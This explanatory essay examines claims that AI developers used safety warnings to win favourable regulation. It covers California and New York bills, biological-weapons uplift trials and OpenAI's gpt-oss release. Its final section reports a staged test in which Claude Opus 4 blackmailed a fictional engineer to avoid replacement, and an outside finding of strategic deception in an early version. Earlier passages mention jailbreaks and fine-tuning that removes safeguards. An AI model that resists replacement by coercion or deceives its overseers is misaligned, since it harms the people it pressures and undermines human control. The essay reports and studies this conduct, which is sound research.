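Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught Altman at Stanford, made the accusation in an interview with The Australian Financial Review later in 2023. He said some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they were creating fear of human extinction. According to Business Insider, he said lobbyists had used that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He was especially worried about licensing requirements.

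On 29 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Tangermann reports in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun feared that a few companies would control what everyone reads and learns through AI. DailyAI reproduced a passage in which he also told the people he was arguing with, including the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were "giving ammunition" to lobbyists seeking a ban on open AI research. His account fits Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, with worried academics as the Baptists.

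In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

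Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) responded more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He noted that California's new AI law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This argument covers only start-ups that buy Anthropic's models. The exemption is a better answer for start-ups that train their own models and so compete with Anthropic.

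The accusers had interests too. Meta, LeCun's employer, published the weights of its LLaMA models, so a rule against open weights would have hurt it, and Sacks had made his career investing in technology companies. Accusations of regulatory capture can help companies avoid regulation, just as warnings of danger can help them obtain it. Neither side's motives show who was right, and the companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence.

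### Rules that would have cost something

If developers raise alarms to hold back smaller competitors, they should support rules that raise those competitors' costs, especially for open-weight developers, and resist rules that mainly bind themselves. Support for a rule that costs them little is weak evidence of their motives, so their responses to expensive rules are more informative.

When Altman testified to the Senate, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on uses of AI it classes as high-risk. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023, using documents it had obtained from EU institutions, that OpenAI had lobbied officials the previous year against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The text the European Parliament approved that month did not class such systems as high-risk in themselves. Eight days after the Senate hearing,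 Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but might have to leave Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

This fits the expectation that developers resist rules on themselves, but it also fits what Altman had told the Senate. He wanted strict rules for future models, while the European proposal concerned products OpenAI already sold. A company that sincerely expected the danger to come later could take both positions, and so could one that wanted credit for inviting regulation without the burden of complying with it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, puts its strictest model rules on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which it presumes to pose systemic risk. It exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they exceed that threshold.

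California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over disasters. Hardly any start-up spent $100 million on a training run, so the cost would have fallen on OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and a few others.

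OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. Ng, by contrast, thought OpenAI wanted rules that would crush small developers, but OpenAI opposed this bill even though it spared them. The episode is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI planned to shut out start-ups. It better supports the view that OpenAI became less enthusiastic about regulation when the rules were specific and applied to itself.

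Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked for changes to the bill, including weaker powers for the state to act before any harm had occurred, and lawmakers adopted several of them. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and found some parts ambiguous or worrying, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A year later he told KQED that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" because precise testing requirements would soon go out of date (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

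That objection has some merit, since testing methods do change quickly, but a company that wanted to choose its own tests would say the same thing. Anthropic's cautious approval still counts against the simplest form of the charge, because the bill would have exposed it to lawsuits but not its small competitors. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models, the same limit that protected small developers. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

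### The laws that passed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which replaced most of the earlier bill's requirements with disclosure rules. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill also protected whistleblowers at AI companies of any size, according to KQED. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

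New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 to regulate developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. After she signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law while continuing to ask for a federal one.

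| Measure | Developers it covers | Developers it spares | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal, 2023 | Those above a threshold of computing or capability | Makers of less capable models, who would face lighter rules | Licence, tests and audits |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Those whose models cost over $100 million and used over 10^26 operations | Nearly all start-ups and universities | Testing, audits, shutdown ability, lawsuits |
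| SB 53, signed in 2025 | In full, those with a model trained on over 10^26 operations and annual revenue over $500 million | Anyone below 10^26 operations; heavy users of computing with lower revenue have fewer duties | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | As in SB 53, after the amendments | Smaller firms and accredited universities | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours |

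The revenue threshold matters because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that safety documents, tests and lawyers cost any developer $5 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance, and a company with $600 million would spend 0.8 per cent. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, would spend less than a hundredth of one per cent. Without an exemption, the start-up would therefore spend a share of its revenue thousands of times larger than Anthropic's, which is the kind of burden Ng and Sacks feared.

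With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing, or very little if it has used enough computing to owe the shorter list of duties. Because the rule adds little or nothing to small rivals' costs, a large developer gains no sales from them and still pays for its own compliance. A developer that wanted to use SB 53 to crush start-ups would have asked for a low threshold or none, but Anthropic says it proposed the exemption. Amodei told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", which suggests the accusation of regulatory capture had influenced Anthropic's position.

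Thresholds don't remove the problem entirely. A company that grows past $500 million in revenue takes on the full cost at once. Investors may weigh that when they back a challenger, although a cost of 1 per cent of revenue is unlikely to deter many. A computing threshold can also reach smaller firms over time, because more companies can afford 10^26 operations as chips get cheaper. But a better training method could let a company build a dangerous model while staying well below the threshold. Altman told the Senate that any such threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms.

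### What remains of the charge

The exemptions answer the claim that developers used fear to shut out start-ups, but not critics' claim that they used it to obtain mild rules. Amodei said that Anthropic "actually already does" what SB 53's transparency rules require, and that if Anthropic could manage it, other large companies could too. The law therefore cost Anthropic almost nothing. Among its competitors, it raised costs only for large companies that published less about their safety work, and they could easily afford the increase. A company would support such a law whether it believed its warnings or wanted an inexpensive reputation for responsibility.

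Both leading developers helped shape the state rules. Wiener narrowed SB 53 to the largest developers in the week before Anthropic endorsed it, and Politico reported that OpenAI appeared to have contributed to the amendments. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written to Newsom urging him not to adopt rules that might push start-ups out of California. The letter did not name SB 53, but Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, called it "filled with misleading garbage" about the bill, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Critics who allege regulatory capture worry mainly that rules will harm start-ups, and OpenAI cited that harm as a reason to regulate less. A large company could use the same argument to protect itself, since defeating a bill over its supposed effect on start-ups would also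 spare the largest firms.

That October, The Decoder wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse SB 53 openly, and mentioned reports that OpenAI had put legal pressure on some of the law's supporters. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic backed, at least cautiously, two state bills that applied mainly to itself and its largest competitors. OpenAI, by contrast, opposed SB 1047 and discouraged state rules in 2025, then accepted the mild laws once they had passed. LeCun accused both companies of regulatory capture without distinguishing between their records.

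A developer's preference for national regulation is hard to interpret because of pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from passing conflicting AI rules, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, and a federal law could do the same to the states. Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315, and developers have a legitimate reason to want one set of requirements instead of several. But they would also gain if a weak national law replaced stronger state ones. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers, which would have removed obligations without adding new ones.

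Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, but it opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, because the ban would have put nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban would have protected Anthropic from rules like SB 53 for a decade and required nothing in return, so the company's opposition to it is better evidence of sincerity than its support for SB 53.

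OpenAI's position had changed by 2026. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported, three days before Anthropic's Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Both companies also supported two California bills on outside checks. AB 1405 would have the state register AI auditors. SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private organizations to certify developers' safety, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Outside certification could supply the independent confirmation that danger claims usually lack, provided developers cannot choose the certifier they expect to be most lenient. The protection from lawsuits would have been valuable to the largest developers, whose models reach the most people. It would also have weakened developers' incentive to withhold dangerous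 models by reducing their expected liability.

In August 2026 the argument about regulatory capture started again after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. Sacks answered that any AI regulator would be like the DMV, the office that issues driving licences in the US, and would leave models waiting for approval while China went ahead. That objection applies to licensing of the kind Altman proposed in 2023, but it is weaker against SB 53, which does not make companies wait for approval. Kahn conceded that large firms find compliance easier, but pointed out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of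 them.

Baker instead complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to new data centres. If he is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic along with the rest of the industry. Amodei blamed the public's hostility on a "crisis of trust" and said that companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Alarm also carries political risks. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a far heavier intervention than the disclosure laws Anthropic had supported.

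The charge remains strongest for open weights, because an exemption for small companies does not exempt open models. Meta's revenue is far above every threshold. SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care over modified copies of its model, unless whoever modified it had spent more than $10 million. Meta could not have cut off people who misused weights it had already published, so this duty would have been harder for it to meet than for OpenAI or Anthropic. SB 53 avoids most of this problem, since a developer can publish a safety framework whether or not it publishes the weights.

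LeCun returned to the subject in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. He accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In 2026, Amodei said the rules should leave room for open weights "while also addressing the specific risks that they bring". Sacks replied that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies thought it too powerful to centralize. Neither explained how a law could limit the release of a dangerous open model without helping the companies that sell access to closed ones. Because any such limit would bring those companies some commercial gain, the case for it depends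 on how much extra harm open weights would allow. The debate over that harm has centred on biological weapons.

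## Biological-weapons findings and the withholding of model weights

By July 2025, every safety framework published by a frontier developer mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, whereas most weapons do their damage in one place. Anthropic added that supplies and equipment had become cheaper and easier to get, so the public's protection depends more on attackers lacking knowledge and skill. Developers fear that large language models (LLMs) could supply that knowledge.

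A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off people who misuse it. A release also "cannot feasibly be reversed", because people who have downloaded the weights can pass them on, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency to which OpenAI had sent its comment on open weights. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than training a model. Users sometimes bypass closed models' safeguards too, with cleverly worded requests known as jailbreaks, but the developer can then fix the weakness.

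Neither point shows that a model is dangerous, since a published chess program can't be recalled either. The case for withholding weights depends on how much a model without safeguards would help someone make a biological weapon. In 2023, researchers began measuring this in studies with human participants.

### A hackathon without an internet-only group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, described a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which seventeen people, from beginners to graduate students in biology, played bioterrorists who openly stated their purpose and asked for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because people now have immunity from its descendants, which makes a new pandemic unlikely.

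The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest model with published weights: Meta's own version and "Spicy", a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training. Because the participants did not hide their aims, Meta's version refused almost every time, as a future model with perfect safeguards would. The Spicy version nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more helpful than Meta's. Nobody assembled a complete plan in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning had cost about $200, while the researchers estimated that training Llama 2 from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million.

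The hackathon had no group that used only the internet. Comparing the two versions shows how much the refusals matter, but not how much either version helps beyond a search engine, so the study did not measure uplift. Gopal and colleagues expected this objection and replied that they did not claim the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a model saves non-experts time and makes a project look feasible, which affects what people attempt. That is plausible, but an internet-only group would have shown how much time the model saved. The researchers also questioned the Spicy model themselves and got the pieces that participants had missed, but they already knew what to ask.

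The paper has much stronger evidence that anyone can remove safeguards cheaply than that the models are dangerous. The researchers conceded that models at the time were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish, and based their conclusion on future ones. They proposed that developers who publish weights, or let them be stolen, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it, and have to insure against it. This would mainly burden open-weight developers. The researchers worked at a university and biosecurity non-profits, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, so they had no closed model to sell, but companies that did would have gained from the proposal.

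### One hundred participants and a government report

In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a trial that included an internet-only group. OpenAI noted that earlier work, including the hackathon, had shown that models could give out dangerous information, but not whether they made it easier to get than the internet did. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions.

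Each person completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks, and expert graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain each one.

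OpenAI summarized this result as "at most a mild uplift". The trial was too small to firmly establish that upper limit, because by OpenAI's own account it could detect only very large effects. OpenAI acknowledged elsewhere in the post that GPT-4 may have helped the experts and that nobody had decided how large a gain would matter. It also reported that participants found dangerous information online more easily than it had expected, which reduces the amount a model can add. OpenAI already sold GPT-4, so a mild result suited it, and it did not claim to have found an alarming new capability. It presented the method as a "tripwire" for later models.

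The NTIA reported in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. It examined the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add to what closed models, search engines and already published models make possible. It concluded that no current model, open or closed, offered help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons beyond what information on the internet provided. It judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later.

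The NTIA's statement about uplift was stronger than OpenAI's result, which was too uncertain to show whether GPT-4 helped. The agency in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. It admitted that evidence that could justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had published the dangerous weights.

### The uplift trial of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic reversed the burden of proof. Its safety policy groups precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it had released every earlier model under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to stop capable criminals and terrorists, but not governments. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, with tighter security around the weights and filters that check questions and answers for help with biological weapons.

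Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. According to *Claude 4*, a set of technical notes on the model, the internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio of the two scores, or uplift, was 2.53, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, which would have required a score of 70 per cent.

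A difference of 38 points is large, but the uplift figure is imprecise. If each score were wrong by its full margin of error, in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. *Claude 4 You*, a blog post on the launch, points out that a fivefold uplift on 25 per cent would require a score of 125 per cent. The scores also grade written plans, so a score of 63 per cent does not mean a 63 per cent chance of making a weapon. One serious error can ruin an otherwise good plan.

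Other tests gave mixed results. Anthropic's system card reported that Opus 4 did substantially better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two long virology tasks. But it outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic considered the grading of those questions unreliable. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reported that experts who probed the model saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also "critical errors" that would have stopped many attackers.

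### What "cannot rule out" means

In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It did not announce that the model could help people build weapons. Its policy requires stronger safeguards unless Anthropic has established that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quoted Anthropic's reason for acting, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

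The rule makes sense because leaving out necessary safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as the safeguards that prevent it. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance of catastrophe without them exceeds 1 per cent. A developer that puts the chance at 5 per cent should adopt them, even though it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Waiting for proof would leave the model unprotected until somebody had succeeded in using it to cause harm.

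An announcement made under this rule therefore carries less information than it seems. It means that the developer's estimate of the danger has passed a low bar, but the developer reports it as a model reaching a named level. Poor tests can also push a model over the bar. On one virology test, specialists averaged 22.1 per cent, and Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged not to need ASL-3, already scored higher, so the test could no longer help to clear any later model. A small trial with wide margins of error has the same weakness. In principle, a developer that wanted the prestige of a dangerous model could test carelessly and then say it could not rule the danger out.

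Anthropic tested more carefully than most developers. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, though it did not credit OpenAI for its GPT-4 trial eighteen months earlier. Anthropic also started work on the protections before Opus 4 was ready. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected models soon after Sonnet 3.7 to come closer to the threshold. A company preparing for a real danger would start early, but doing so also meant that Anthropic had a new safety level ready to announce before the final results came in.

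The caution was easy to miss in the press coverage. The verb in TIME's headline, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, suggests that the model had set off an alarm. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise described Opus 4 as the first Anthropic model to "trigger" ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, contributed to this impression. In an interview copied on the Longterm Wiki, he spoke of someone trying to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He hedged with "suggests" and "might", but he still linked a new product to a pandemic.

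In its September post, Anthropic wrote that its aim was "not alarmism", that it was discussing an unlikely event with very serious consequences, and that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk. The post opened with two firms that use Claude for biological research and included a chart in which Claude overtook specialists at solving virology problems. A laboratory choosing software could read that evidence of danger as a sign of the model's quality.

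### ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's open weights

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper by OpenAI staff, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI had "treated" ChatGPT agent as High. "Treated" refers to the safeguards OpenAI chose to apply, but a customer or reporter who sees only the word "High" may take it as a measurement of the model's abilities.

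Such ratings tend to stay in place. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In July 2026 it was still applying ASL-3 to its new Claude Opus 5, which it said it would "treat" as able to help with known weapons but not new kinds.

In August 2025, a month after the ChatGPT agent rating, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its abilities. They then gave it a web browser and trained it on biological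 problems.

OpenAI did not release this altered model. It scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. On external tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as the altered model.

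The study addressed the main criticism of open releases, which is that developers test the safe version of a model while attackers use an altered one. The comparison was harder on gpt-oss than on competing open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models in the same way and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The results also suggested that removing dangerous knowledge from the training data was unlikely to solve the problem. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology as a comparable model trained without that cut.

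OpenAI justified the release partly by the small difference between gpt-oss and models that anyone could already download. But small differences add up. If five developers in turn each publish a model 4 points better than the last, open models improve by 20 points. The NTIA had warned that its own marginal test did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones existed. OpenAI also argued that even the altered model stayed below High, which avoids this problem. But OpenAI defines High, ran most of the tests and judged the result itself, so outsiders could confirm only part of this claim.

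### 153 novices in a laboratory

These studies all measured what people or models could write, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the developers' safety filters off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

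Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62. People with models also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

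These models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in the eight-week trial, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial did not cover acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory. It also provides little evidence about experts, who can recognize a model's mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst case. The models it tested were several generations old by late 2026.

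Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with access came to think the models were less helpful. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | 17 | Sought information for 1–3 hours | No such group | Nobody had a complete plan; one came close |
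| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Answered five written tasks | Baseline | Accuracy up 0.88 (experts) or 0.25 (students) out of 10; not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Wrote a plan over up to two days | 25% | 63% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 6.6% completed the core tasks | 5.2% completed the core tasks |

Opus 4 was among the models in both of the last two trials. Its users wrote much better plans in Anthropic's trial, but access to it and other leading models did not visibly raise completion rates in the laboratory trial. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, with eight people, had also found no uplift. The trials differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that written tests overstate how much models help novices. Anthropic had called its written trial an imperfect proxy for real attacks.

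### Who warned and who published

Anthropic and OpenAI, which published these trials and announced the higher ratings, both make money by selling access to closed models. The Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trial for Meta or DeepSeek, which had published the weights of strong models. This fits the suspicion that biological warnings serve the closed business model, but it could also be because open-weight developers have a reason not to look for such dangers. A closed developer that finds one can announce it, add filters and go on selling, while an open-weight developer would have to stop publishing its weights. The silence of open-weight developers is therefore not evidence that their models are safe.

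Within two months, OpenAI rated a closed model High for biological capability and then published the weights of gpt-oss. That counts against the claim that it uses biology as a pretext for keeping all weights private. But o3, which OpenAI sold, was stronger than gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the company did not release the weights of its best model. OpenAI also profits from its models' skill in biology. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes an OpenAI model built for life sciences research, which the company offers to "trusted developers" working on defences against biological threats. Customers want such a model for its skill in biology, and its danger justifies limiting who can use it.

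ASL-3 burdened Anthropic, but much less than withholding Opus 4 would have. Its filters add what the company called moderate computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions, and its security measures include more than 100 controls. Kaplan told TIME that the company was trying to block only the worst biological misuse, and the magazine explained that broader limits would have made Claude less useful than its rivals. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic lets some users have models without them. Anthropic sold Opus 4 to the public throughout and had never published its weights, so it gave up little revenue. Under the reasoning on costly signals, observers could therefore learn only a little about the danger from its precautions.

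The laboratory trial is better evidence that the developers were sincere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio helped pay for it, and Anthropic described itself as a co-sponsor. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. A company that wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to fund an experiment that might show its models were of little use to a novice terrorist, which was roughly the main result. But a reassuring result also helps a company that sells chatbots, so the funding does not show that the developers were indifferent to profit.

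Some parts of the case for withholding weights have better evidence than others. Wallace and colleagues confirmed that a skilled team can remove a model's refusals almost entirely, and nobody disputes that a release is permanent. Trials up to 2026 did not show that an unprotected model would give a novice much practical help, so the case for withholding weights rests mostly on models more capable than those tested. The case is strongest for a developer's best model, because its weights would add the most to what an attacker can already download. Those weights would also be worth the most to competitors, so the developer has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold them, and outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which reason led to it.

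## The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4, 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and published a system card of more than 120 pages. The passage that made headlines was on page 28 and described a staged office scenario, unrelated to weapons, in which Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair unless the company dropped its plan to replace the model.

Writing a threatening email takes no rare skill. The virology tests had measured what the model could do, which researchers call its capability. The office test concerned its propensity, meaning how readily it does things nobody asked for.

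### An assistant with two options

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), researchers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it invented emails to read. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any user's message, the researchers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

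When the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values, Opus 4 threatened in 84 per cent of runs to reveal the affair if it was replaced. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the values differed. Earlier Claude models also made the threat, but less often. Anthropic did not say in that passage how many runs it had done.

Anthropic explained how it had elicited the blackmail. Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the researchers designed a scenario in which its only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

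In its summary, Anthropic wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones, and that it did not see a major new risk. This is consistent with the 84 per cent figure, which comes from a single scenario that Anthropic had built to produce blackmail, because "rare" describes the model's behaviour across everything Anthropic tried.

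Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against using that version even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed most of this to the early version's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, which it said it had since largely corrected. It had no Apollo results for the finished model, so the strongest outside warning applied to a version that Anthropic never sold. Anthropic still published the advice in its launch document, which a company writing only for customers would have left out.

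### What the headlines dropped

The forced choice was described one paragraph below the 84 per cent figure, but the headlines left it out. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) did not mention a test in its headline. The word "ability" is strictly correct, since a single run can establish that a model is able to do something. The Decoder's headline said that Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced, which made an invented character sound like a real victim. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84 per cent figure and Apollo's remark about deception, but left out the forced choice and the fact that Apollo had tested an early version.

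Fortune (2025) stated the test's conditions in a single sentence, calling the test "fictional and highly contrived" and concluding only that the model could reason unethically when its prompt gave it survival-like goals and the scenario left it no ethical options.

Anthropic contributed to the problem by reporting how often the model resorted to blackmail when it had no alternative, but not how often it did so when it had one. As a result, the only number a reporter could quote from the passage was the alarming one.

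### The same test on rivals' models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up covering 16 models from itself, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. According to Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, the researchers wrote that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. Nolan, NDTV and iAfrica reported these rates:

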